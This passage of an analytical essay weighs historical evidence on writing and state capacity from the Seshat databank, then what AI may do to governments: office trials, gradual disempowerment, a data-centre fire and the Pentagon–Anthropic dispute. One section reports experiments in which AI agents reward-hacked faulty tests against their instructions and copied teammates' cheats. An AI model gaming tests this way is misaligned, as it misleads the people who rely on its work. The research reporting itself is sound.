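Wand fitted this model to both of Scheffer and colleagues' datasets. Their ageing model did better on a standard score of fit, but only by about 1.1 points on the MOROS data, a negligible gap, and by slightly more on the Seshat data. Wand does not claim to have refuted the ageing model. But if a model without ageing fits almost as well, the rise in risk is only weak support for any theory in which states decay from within, including those that blame expensive administration.

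Wand's model doesn't include writing, but it is easy to add. Suppose literate and non-literate states both last 200 years on average. Suppose also that, because of archives, historians have a 90 percent chance of knowing about a literate state that lasted only 50 years, but a 22 percent chance for a non-literate one, as in the example. The recorded literate states will then have an average lifespan of about 220 years, and the recorded non-literate ones 300. Writing will seem to have shortened the lives of states by about 80 years, even though it had no effect.

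### The moralizing-gods study

The best-known error in research with Seshat came from missing evidence about religion. According to the Big Gods hypothesis, people cooperate better with strangers if they believe a god punishes theft and lying, so such beliefs helped large societies to form. Whitehouse and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Nature* using 55 variables on 414 polities in 30 regions. They concluded that belief in moralizing gods appeared only after societies had reached around a million people, which would mean that the belief did not cause the growth.

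Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, examined the computer code behind this result. Seshat's coders had entered "unknown" or "suspected unknown" for moralizing gods in 490 of the 801 observations (61 percent). The code changed all of these to zero, meaning that the society had no such gods, and the original article did not mention this. Most of the unknowns came from societies of fewer than a million people.

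Writing largely determined which values were missing. The study's definition of moralizing gods required written evidence, so a small society without writing could seldom qualify until a literate outsider arrived. In Hawai'i, for example, the dataset dated moralizing gods to the arrival of Europeans, who wrote down the islanders' beliefs. Studies of Polynesian religion suggest that, well before then, Hawaiians believed in spirits who punished wrongdoing. In eleven of the twelve regions in the main test, Seshat recorded moralizing gods only as unknown, never as absent, before their first recorded presence.

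Beheim and colleagues reran the analysis with three standard methods for missing data, one of which drops the unknown cases. The original study had put the threshold for moralizing gods at 0.6 on a complexity scale from 0 to 1. In all three reanalyses, societies reached the same probability of having such gods at a complexity of about 0.

The original study also compared how fast complexity grew in the seven centuries before and after the gods first appeared in the records, and found faster growth before. When Beheim and colleagues dated each first appearance a century earlier, growth was faster afterwards. The result was this sensitive to the dates because conquerors or missionaries had brought the first documented moralizing religion to six of the twelve regions. In the Deccan, Sogdiana and the Kachi Plain, the population in the data rose from a few thousand to around 20 million within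 a century as empires annexed these regions. The result depended on whether that jump fell just before or just after the date assigned to the gods. Without the six regions, Beheim and colleagues found no significant difference in growth before and after.

Whitehouse's team disagreed that this undermined its conclusion. Its reply, *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, argues that complex societies certainly existed before moralizing religion arrived in six of the twelve regions. It adds that changing the result for even three of the other six would require the beliefs to be at least 500 years older than their first written record. However, Beheim and colleagues' model put the average gap at about 960 years, but it had to extrapolate into periods with no data. The date when missionaries arrived also doesn't show what people believed before.

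*Nature* published the retraction in 2021, according to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos. The Seshat team accepted that turning unknowns into zeros during the analysis was a mistake, but thought that the coders should have entered "absent" or "inferred absent" in many of those cases in the first place. The team then revised the data and published a new version, Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues' *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2022). This study used more detailed variables and tested causes more directly, and it again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods. The 2019 paper described one as following the other, whereas Turchin summarises the causal result by saying that complexity and moralizing religion are strongly correlated but neither causes the other, because farming and warfare drive both.

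Some of the critics, led by Benjamin Purzycki, objected that the team had merely relabelled missing values as "inferred absences". Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) answer in *Big Gods and big science* that they published 210 pages of narrative and 219 pages of tables to justify the codes. Hawai'i is now coded as having some form of moralizing punishment from 1000 CE, long before European contact, while the Mande people of the Inland Niger Delta are still coded "unknown" because the evidence is too thin. This is an improvement because a critic can now dispute each inference separately.

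Some of the inferences still cover very long periods. For the Paris Basin from 3200 to 27 BCE, coders inferred that morality was not the main concern of religion, because no known pre-Christian polytheism in Europe had it as its main concern. The guess is reasonable, but it relies on later writers' accounts of religions thousands of years younger.

### Officials who appear only in documents

The same error could affect the evidence on government. Archaeologists can dig up a granary or a palace, but they usually learn about judges, examinations for officials or law codes only from written records. If coders mark these as absent wherever there are no documents, writing and government will seem to arrive together, even if judges had been working for centuries before anyone wrote about them. This favours the view that states need information technology, and it probably inflates the correlation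 between record-keeping and government in the 2018 analysis. The data on population and territory are less vulnerable, since archaeologists can estimate both from settlements.

If officials appeared in the evidence only a century after the first documents, because later archives survive better, writing would seem to predict the growth of government. Turchin and colleagues' later regression found no clear effect of record-keeping on that growth. Because this bias cannot easily explain that result, it is more informative than a positive one would have been.

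Evidence of writing can disappear too. Beheim and colleagues note that for the Kachi Plain, in what is now Pakistan, Seshat lists writing from 2500 BCE, none for the next two polities, and writing again from 300 BCE. People there may have stopped writing when the Indus cities declined, or they may have written on materials that rotted. Researchers need to know which happened before they can say whether record-keeping ended after the cities declined.

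### Copies of a few scripts

Even with complete evidence, researchers would still face Galton's problem, which is that societies resemble those they are near or related to and so are not independent cases. *Neighbours and relatives*, an article on testing causes in cultural evolution, gives a modern example. Countries with more Nobel prizes tend to have more IKEA stores, because both are concentrated in northern Europe.

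Writing provides very few independent cases, because nearly every literate state outside Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and Mesoamerica borrowed a script or the idea of one. If states and writing had no causal connection and either was equally likely to come first, the probability that states came first in all four places would be about 6 percent (1/2⁴). Even a perfect pattern would therefore just miss the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. If Egyptians got the idea from Mesopotamia, as some scholars think, only three cases remain and the probability rises to 12.5 percent.

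Counting hundreds of borrowed scripts as separate cases can make the evidence seem much stronger than it is. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured this kind of error by simulating data for 236 modern nations. In their simulations, two variables had no causal connection, but neighbouring nations tended to have similar values. An ordinary regression should find a false link in 5 percent of such datasets, but it found one in up to 77 percent when the similarity between neighbours was strong. When the similarity came from shared cultural ancestry instead, it found one in up to 36 percent.

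Researchers have tried several remedies. Murdock and White chose societies that were far apart, Opie and Atkinson used family trees of languages, and Turchin and colleagues added the characteristics of neighbours and linguistic relatives to their regressions. Claessens and colleagues found that when neighbours were strongly similar, simple controls for latitude, longitude or language family still left false links in more than half of the datasets. They prefer models that use the distances between all pairs of nations, both on the map and on a tree of languages. When they reanalysed twelve published correlations this way, six were compatible with no relationship.

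Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, found a hint about which traits are most affected. They trained a neural network to fill gaps in the Seshat data. Giving it information about nearby polities and related languages improved its predictions for texts and money but worsened them for the other seven complexity characteristics, including writing systems. They did not investigate why. Still, texts and money contribute much of the second component, on which Shin and colleagues based their thresholds model, so part of that component may reflect who a polity's neighbours were.

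### Two types of society or two piles of data

On the main complexity score, Seshat's observations form two clusters, one around −4 with mostly small, early polities and one around 2 with mostly large, later ones. Few polities fall between them, where Shin and colleagues placed both of their thresholds. If the clusters are two stable types of society, writing might move a society from one to the other. If they result from how the team sampled history, the gap between them is weak evidence about the role of writing.

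Miranda and Freeman think the types are real. They took the 271 polities for which coders had filled in at least 75 percent of the 51 variables, and used a program to group those with similar values. It found five clusters, which also formed two larger groups. The lower group contained villages and chiefdoms, and the upper one contained states such as the Ottoman Empire. The middle cluster, which includes Rome under its kings, seemed to be a transition between them. Societies typically stayed in it for 200 to 500 years, but could remain in the other clusters for millennia. The polities that had a script were almost exactly those in the middle cluster and the two above it.

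To test whether the clusters could have arisen by chance, Miranda and Freeman measured how close each polity was to its own cluster compared with the others. The average was 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, so many polities were near a boundary between clusters. They then made 540 datasets of random numbers and clustered those too. Only 3.9 percent of them had an average above 0.18.

This comparison rules out pure noise, but it is a weak test. Real societies tend to grow over time and their traits grow together, so their data could differ from random numbers even if societies don't settle into two types. An earlier study by Peter Peregrine found a similar pair of groups in a different dataset, which makes the pattern more credible but doesn't explain it.

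Shin and colleagues used a harder test in a paper published one day later, and they describe it in the supplement. They asked whether the piles could arise simply because regions enter the databank at different levels of complexity and on different dates, and polities generally drift towards greater complexity. They divided the main score into ten bins and estimated from the data how often a region moved from each bin to each other bin in 500 years. They then started every simulated region at its real first score and date, and moved it forward using those probabilities.

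The simulation produced two clusters of scores much like the real ones, even though its rules stayed the same in every era. Starting points explained much of the lower cluster, because most regions enter the databank as villages or small chiefdoms, which score low. When the team spread the starting points evenly across all ten bins, the lower cluster shrank considerably.

The speed of change may also contribute to the piles. Because Seshat samples regions every century, it will contain more observations from any stage that societies pass through slowly. It will also contain more from a stage that societies cross at varied speeds, even if the average speed is the same. If every society crosses a stage at speed 1, it takes 1 unit of time. If half cross at speed 1.5 and half at 0.5, the average speed is still 1, but the average time is (2/3 + 2)/2, or 4/3. The team still found the piles after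 removing such differences in speed, so speed cannot be the whole explanation.

Shin and colleagues call the clustering a statistical artefact and present it as a "cautionary tale" for similar datasets. Their evidence suits the question better than Miranda and Freeman's because it takes time into account. But they had very few transitions, described their conclusion as tentative, and could not rule out that complex societies settle into a stable form in the upper cluster. Large literate states may still be a real type, and the lower cluster may be mostly an effect of where the records begin.

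The two clusters also cast doubt on the often-quoted figure of 77 percent for the first component's share of variation because, as Shin and co-workers point out, the method behind it assumes a single cloud of data. After Miranda and Freeman corrected typing errors and filled the gaps differently, the first component's share fell to 68 percent and the second's rose from 6 percent to 13. This supports Shin and colleagues' decision to study the second component, but it also shows how much that component's size depends on the treatment of missing values.

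### Newer releases and older disputes

The Seshat team has made its data easier to check. Equinox2020 contains 47,400 records on 374 polities and 136 variables, selected from the nearly 400,000 values then in the databank. Each record can include a paragraph of reasoning and references as well as a code. Coders can mark a trait as inferred instead of observed, give a likely range for a number, or enter rival estimates. For instance, experts disagree on whether Old Kingdom Memphis had 30,000 or 50,000 inhabitants, so the record contains both figures.

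*The Polaris2025 Seshat Data Release*, by François, Chalstrey and colleagues, describes a larger successor to Equinox2020, with a new database and tools that let outside scholars take part. Equinox2020 remains available so that older analyses can be repeated. For Polaris-2026, Seshat also publishes scripts that compare it with Equinox. Researchers can now rerun a study on both versions and see whether corrections to the data change the answer.

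Even with more data and better software, the codes may still be wrong. In *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues recoded the 2019 paper's religion and ritual variables for twelve early Chinese polities, using entries that experts had written or checked. Fewer than a third of Seshat's codes agreed with theirs. They also argue that Seshat dated moralizing gods in Susiana almost two thousand years too late, citing hymns and royal curses from the Akkadian period that already describe the sun god as a judge.

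They also found that coders had copied many values from one period to the next. For the Middle Yellow River Valley, 110 data points on religion came from only 16 separate observations. The coders used one remark about ritual under the Late Shang dynasty to code every later polity up to the Ming, more than two thousand years later. A researcher who treats the 110 points as independent will get a margin of error that is too small by a factor of about √(110/16), or 2.6.

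The expert codes in Slingerland and colleagues' comparison came from a competing database of religious history that they work on, so the comparison partly measures disagreement between two projects. They also tested religion, which is much harder to code than whether a state had a script. But according to the 2019 paper, research assistants collected the social complexity variables, which include writing, with less supervision from experts. By Slingerland and colleagues' count, Seshat's website listed no expert as having checked the religion or ritual codes for 63 percent of polities. The Seshat team replied that the website had been inaccurate and added more names.

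Slingerland and colleagues criticise the lack of any measure of how often two coders working separately agree. For record-keeping, such a test would take fairly little work, and it would show how much error to expect. Suppose 60 percent of literate states and 10 percent of others have provincial governors, half of all states are literate, and coders misjudge whether a state is literate at random 10 percent of the time. The 50-point gap will shrink to 40 points in the coded data. Mistakes that depend on whether a state had writing are more dangerous, because they can create a gap where none exists.

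The hundred-year step also remains a problem, because a state that lasted 30 years has only about a 30 percent chance of spanning a century mark and so entering Equinox2020. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude the Qin dynasty, which lasted fifteen years between 300 and 200 BCE. Leaving out states that kept detailed registers but collapsed quickly would hide some of the best evidence that records can make a state fragile. Shorter steps would include more of these states, but mainly where someone had written down the dates. For societies without writing, archaeologists often can't date a change to within a century, so shorter steps would widen the gap between what researchers know about literate states and about other societies.

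## How AI is expected to change what governments can do

Governments that use AI leave far more evidence than the Qin dynasty did, but it covers only a few years. Large trials of AI assistants in government offices began around 2024, too recently to show whether the assistants make a state stronger or more fragile. Predictions are based on early trials, theories of why governments serve their citizens, and recent accidents and disputes. Some people expect AI to make administration cheaper and rulers better informed. Others fear that governments will stop needing their citizens, or that many public services will fail at once.

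### Time saved in offices

The best measurements so far are of ordinary office work. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* describes a British trial that gave 20,000 government employees an AI assistant inside Microsoft's office programs from 30 September to 31 December 2024. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports that staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day and that 82 percent did not want to go back to working without it.

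The 26 minutes a day saved in the Copilot trial is about 6 percent of a working day. The government hopes for much more. In *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Horton (2025) reports a target of £45 billion a year in productivity savings across the public sector, with AI central to the plan. If an employee costs £50,000 a year and turns every saved minute into useful work, the saving is worth about £2,900 a year, and reaching the target would take more than 15 million such employees. The British public sector employs about 6 million people, many of them nurses, teachers or soldiers who spend little time on documents. Most of the £45 billion would therefore have to come from software that handles whole tasks instead of helping people write faster. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, have improved a great deal since 2024, so the trial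 probably understates what governments could save now.

Saving staff time also does not necessarily get cases decided sooner. According to UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), the trial examined, among other things, whether the assistant made staff more satisfied and reduced their effort. A citizen is more likely to care how long a decision takes. If a disability claim takes eight weeks, with seven spent waiting for a medical examination and one on paperwork, halving the paperwork time still leaves the claimant waiting seven and a half weeks.

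The average probably also hides large differences between jobs. Britain's Department for Business and Trade, which received 1,000 of the licences, did its own evaluation and identified groups of users who may benefit more than others (Thomas and Woolgar 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). A better test of state capacity would be to give the tools to randomly chosen benefit offices and compare how many correct decisions each office made, taking into account those that claimants later overturned on appeal.

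### Taxes, languages and officials

Governments might gain more from finding out things that were previously too expensive to check. In 2022 the French tax authority announced that software examining aerial photographs had found more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools in nine departments, worth about 10 million euros in tax. That is roughly 500 euros a pool, which may not justify sending an inspector to check every garden. A pool raises the tax on its owner's house, so each discovery increased revenue, whereas corrections to Napoleon's land register mostly redistributed a fixed tax bill among landowners.

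The same methods can do serious harm when they are wrong. The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using software that scored applicants for risk. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Ottoman officials struggled to collect accurate information from people who spoke other languages, and this weakened the state. Cheap AI translation would help with this problem, because a clerk can now use it to read a claim in almost any major language. But a family that distrusts the tax office may still give false answers.

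AI could also help rulers watch their own officials. In the earlier example of the Chinese emperor, a magistrate had a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 silver coins, so stealing 150 was profitable. If software read the accounts of every county and caught half of all thefts, the expected penalty would rise to 500 coins and the theft would no longer be profitable. However, the magistrates write the accounts, and once they learn which figures attract attention, they may change those figures instead of stealing less.

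More capacity is not necessarily good for the people a government rules. In *Economic Origins of Digital Dictatorship and Democracy*, Lane and Li model how technology that lets monopolies extract more from consumers also lets states use force more efficiently. For instance, police could use location data that a company collected to sell advertising to find out who attended a protest. Fourcade and Gordon argue in *Learning Like a State* that a state built around data may be less accountable than its predecessors, even though it promises more transparency.

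Governments can also get data that companies have collected. Carugati, Loyle and Steinberg open *The Sensitive Politics Of Information For Digital States* with Vice's 2020 report that the American military had a contract with a company whose product gathers location data from phone app users. They think governments face difficult choices in bargaining with technology companies and citizens, because a state may lose legitimacy by getting the information it wants.

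In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier (2025) warn that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, could upset the balance of power between state and society. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the two are about equally strong. AGI could give a government overwhelming powers of surveillance. It could also give companies and other groups so much power that the government can no longer govern them.

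### Why governments might need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the most developed case that AI will weaken the link between states and their people. It argues that people could lose control gradually, through many ordinary decisions to use AI where it works better than a person, whereas most stories of AI catastrophe involve a sudden seizure of power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that governments, markets and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, but don't do so automatically. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also simply because the systems can't run without human work. The researchers suspect that the second kind of influence may be more important for states, and that people underestimate it because they have never seen a state without it.

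A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income and often give their citizens less say. Suppose a government gets 90 of every 100 dollars of its revenue from people's work, and that closing opposition newspapers would make a tenth of the workforce strike or emigrate. The government would lose 9 dollars by closing them. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and people's work brought in only 10 dollars, it would lose 1 dollar. A ruler who valued closing the newspapers at 5 dollars would do so only in the second case.

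Governments also need people to enforce their decisions. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and police officers have relatives among the people they police. Automated weapons and surveillance would reduce the number of people whose consent a ruler needs and make it easier to stop a revolt before it began. Officials in courts and ministries use their own judgement when a rule produces an absurd result. If AI systems wrote and interpreted most laws, people might need AI to understand their own rights.

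A government might accept these changes because it fears falling behind a rival state or wants to cut the cost of administration. It may also prefer software to officials who take bribes, build up their own followings or object to orders on principle. Kulveit and colleagues add the condition that the government must be able to control the software.

Changes in one area then make changes in other areas harder to resist. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, a share that has been fairly stable for over a century. If AI took over most of that work, the companies that owned the AI would have more money to spend on lobbying, and citizens would have less money to oppose them. At first people might still be rich, well governed and free to vote, but have less and less influence over what their governments did. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment".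 In the extreme case, which they call "absolute disempowerment", people might struggle to get food, land or energy. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, since each one could do what its operators asked while the government as a whole lost its reasons to look after people.

### Objections to the argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can't be relied on to keep one another in check, because they can also influence one another in harmful ways. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth to shape both laws and public attitudes. Voters could make governments tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would still leave citizens vulnerable, because they would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. They would have to rely on its continued goodwill.

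Rentier states may be a weaker precedent for AI than they seem. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it still is. Elections, courts and trade unions may protect people even after a government stops needing their taxes. But Norwegians still pay high taxes and serve in the army and police, so their experience can't show what would happen if a government needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their service.

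Being needed may also never have protected people much. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states which depended entirely on human labour have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They claim only that this dependence limited the damage, because a state that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. That limit is real, but millions of people sometimes died before a state reached it.

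*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. AI companies need customers, investors, electricity and chip factories. If mass unemployment led to unrest or a collapse in spending, progress might stall before governments could do without people. But a government that already had capable AI could keep using it even if the technology stopped improving.

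A government that needs fewer taxpayers and soldiers has less reason to please them, but it doesn't follow that people will lose their influence permanently. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the change with measures such as AI's share of national output and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. For states, the share of revenue that still comes from people's wages and spending would be at least as useful a measure. If that share stayed high while AI spread through the economy, governments would still depend on people for money, and the main reason to expect people to lose influence would be missing.

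### A fire at a data centre

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow change that may take decades, but a government can also lose its ability to function in an evening. On 26 September 2025, workers were moving lithium batteries at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon when sparks started a fire. Lee (2025), in *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*, gives an early count of 647 government systems in the centre, 96 of them directly damaged by the fire. The rest also went offline. Officials later raised the total number of systems to 709.

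According to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*, the failure disrupted postal deliveries, digital identity cards and the government's main website for public services. Families had trouble booking cremations, and companies couldn't use the state's procurement system. Civil servants lost their email and turned to private messaging apps. The government restored the last three systems on 29 December.

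The permanent loss was the officials' own files. Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* reports that 858 terabytes on a shared drive had no backup, and that the centre's director told reporters during the recovery that nothing else significant had been lost.

State auditors later described a more serious failure (Kim, 2026, *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*). The fire service had also permanently lost a large collection of data. As with the shared drive, the centre had not backed it up because the files were large and had no standard format. For 237 of the 709 systems, the centre kept the originals and the backups in the same server room. Only 54 systems had a disaster-recovery system, and the centre managed to use just seven of those. The auditors put the total damage at 351 billion won (about 260 million dollars), with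 more than two-thirds of it in indirect losses such as destroyed work files and wasted time.

They blamed people more than technology. Unregistered subcontractors had cut the power to only one of eight battery racks. The centre's staff asked firefighters not to spray water for fear of damaging the computers, so firefighters began spraying about three hours after the fire started. In 2024 the centre had refused a fire inspection, saying its server rooms were a secure area.

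The fire is good evidence that putting records in one place can turn a small accident into a national one, but weak evidence that such an accident can bring down a state. The damage was little more than 0.01 percent of South Korea's annual output, and the police, army and courts did not collapse. Some offices coped well. The disease control agency lost its automatic reporting system for a month, but it took urgent reports on a telephone hotline and had online forms for other diseases ready within a day. Clinics telephoned or faxed their cases to local health centres, which filled in the forms. For the main diseases the agency checked afterwards, the temporary system had recorded 3,913 cases, compared with 4,098 in the restored database.

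That improvisation depended on doctors and local officials who already knew what to report and whom to call. AI had nothing to do with the fire, but it could make a similar failure harder to cope with. If an agency had replaced most of its staff with software, the same accident might disable both the records and the software, leaving few people who knew how to work without them. Backups in another city would greatly reduce this risk. Han (2026), in *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*, reports that the South Korean government plans disaster-recovery arrangements for 97 major systems by 2028 and will close the Daejeon centre in 2030.

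### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government with excellent backups may still depend on a company for the software that reads them. The American military's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, shows how this kind of arrangement can fail. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which let it exclude Claude from military work.

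Anthropic challenged the label in court. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

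On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that he thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The label remained in force while the request was pending.

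A company that supplies a general-purpose model can object to particular uses of it, in a way that a company selling filing cabinets can't, and can change the model after the government has come to rely on it. But the government can exclude the company from contracts and make other contractors wary of using its products. So far the case gives more reason to worry about suppliers depending on the state than the reverse, because the Pentagon chose to do without Claude and other American companies sell models of similar ability.

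A government that had built its daily work around one model would be in a weaker position. Suppose a tax authority uses a model in 200 procedures, and a team needs two weeks to test each one on a replacement. Ten teams would take 40 weeks. If the supplier withdrew the model with a month's notice, the authority would have to run most of those procedures by hand or on a replacement it hadn't tested for them. A state could avoid this by keeping a second supplier ready or by running a model on its own computers, though both cost money even when nothing goes wrong.

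### The same mistake in many agents

Even when the supplier is reliable, using many copies of one AI model can also lead them all to make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 officials each have a 5 percent chance of misreading a new benefit rule, independently of one another. About 50 will get it wrong, and the number will almost always be between 30 and 70. If 1,000 copies of one model instead share a single 5 percent chance of misreading the rule, the average is still 50, but either all of them get it wrong or none do. Asking a second copy to check the first would not help, because it would make the same mistake.

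AI agents can also learn bad behavior from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected. It could instead act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault.

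In many experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code and whether each submission was accepted or rejected. The table shows results for the OpenAI model that Vaid used most. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
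| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may have taken the word "accepted" as permission, since changing only the label changed how many of them cheated. They also learned a working method from the cheat, which would explain why many copied it even after a reviewer had rejected it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed in the record, where others could read them.

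Vaid tested how far cheating could spread by building twelve networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated every time. After the first round of exposure, 11 percent of the agents Vaid was watching cheated, and three rounds later 30 percent did. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 percent cheated after three rounds.

A public agency could plausibly create the same conditions. For example, its software might accept any benefit claim with every box filled in, and one AI agent might invent a plausible date when a medical form is missing. The software would then mark the file complete, and hundreds of other agents could read it. Testing each agent alone before deployment would probably not reveal the problem, because agents working alone seldom cheated. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and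 making sure warnings reach the team before then.

The results don't show that governments that use many agents will fail this way, because all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Behavior also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. People also copy colleagues who break rules, and Vaid based the predictions on research about that. To find out whether agents make a public agency more fragile than human staff do, researchers would have to give agents and staff the same benefit claims, with supervisors who can overrule them and claimants who can appeal.

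## Whether the historical patterns carry over to AI

Trials of AI office assistants and experiments with AI agents cover only a few years, while the Seshat databank covers about ten thousand, so the long record might help fill gaps in the short one. If good registers made states more capable or more fragile, AI might do the same on a larger scale, provided that it resembles tablets, cords and registers in the ways that mattered, and that the statistics still hold for states very unlike the ones they were drawn from.

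### The case for continuity

Some researchers argue for continuity between writing and AI because they think of a whole society as a computer. In *Computational foundations of the human world*, Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) note that the information a group needs for a decision is nearly always scattered. Each farmer knows one field, and each voter knows one set of preferences. Markets, elections and ministries combine these pieces into a price, a winner or a budget. Writing added an external memory, which let people look up existing solutions instead of working them out again. The researchers describe digital storage and AI-assisted decision-making as "merely the latest expansion" of this ability. Two of them, David Wolpert and Hajime Shimao, also helped develop the thresholds model.

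Some limits on coordination apply to any medium. Thirty people make 435 pairs whether they talk, write letters or send emails. Hamilton and colleagues give another example from computer science. Two offices that each hold an n-bit record must exchange at least n bits to be certain that the records match, however good their scribes or software. They need far fewer if they accept a small chance of error, which shows that a new technique can avoid an old limit.

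However, their claim about AI is a passing remark. They say they study society itself as a kind of computation, rather than how societies use digital algorithms, and they present no data on AI in government. They also acknowledge that the data on most of human history are sparse, noisy and biased.

Wolpert and Harper (2024), in *The computational power of a human society*, describe writing and digital computers as amplifiers of language, which lets a society accumulate information over generations. They suggest estimating a society's computing power from the variety of its occupations, because each occupation is like a set of programs. This makes sense for a kingdom that gains scribes, surveyors and judges. But if AI replaced a country's translators, bookkeepers and claims officers, the measure could fall even as the government processed more information than before.

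Another argument for continuity is that AI models resemble earlier information technologies. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that a large model is a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, much as writing is, and that it is a mistake to see such models mainly as intelligent agents. If they are right, the history of information systems is a natural place to look for AI's likely effects. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on their work, compares models to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. It calls AI "another stage in the Long Industrial Revolution", which suggests comparing it with the last two or three centuries rather than with early states such as Uruk.

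This description suits a chatbot that summarises a report better than it suits software that acts. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The program estimated that a human would have made the move one time in 10,000, and it had learned the move by playing against itself instead of imitating people. Agents that approve payments or write programs also do things that a library can't. Even if models draw on human culture, the history of archives may be a poor guide to their effects.

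### Storing, sending, monitoring, deciding and acting

Calling AI the new printing press doesn't specify which property the two share. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, propose that anyone making such a comparison should specify the activity a technology affects, the principle it follows and the mechanism it uses. The telegraph, for example, brought news faster, but in commodity markets it also made modern financial speculation possible. They also separate consequences of the mechanism itself from those that depend on people's choices. Printing, by its mechanism, made thousands of identical copies possible, but it helped to split the Catholic Church only because people translated religious texts and local princes protected the reformers.

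One can compare AI with older records by looking at what governments do with information. They store it, send it, monitor people with it, make decisions based on it and act on those decisions. Early writing mainly helped with the first three, and governments had to train more people to use more writing.

| Function | Older means | What AI changes | Does the historical evidence apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
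| Storing | Tablets, khipu, registers | Officials can question the records without reading them | Mostly, for the records themselves |
| Sending | Couriers, letters | Software translates, sorts and summarises messages | Partly |
| Monitoring | Censuses, surveys, inspectors | Software can check every case instead of a few | Mostly, for how rulers use information; less, for how much they can collect |
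| Deciding | Councils, judges, ministers | Software recommends or makes decisions | Not the evidence on records, but perhaps the evidence on delegating to officials |
| Acting | Soldiers, tax collectors, labourers | Software and machines carry out decisions | Very little, apart from the evidence on military technology |

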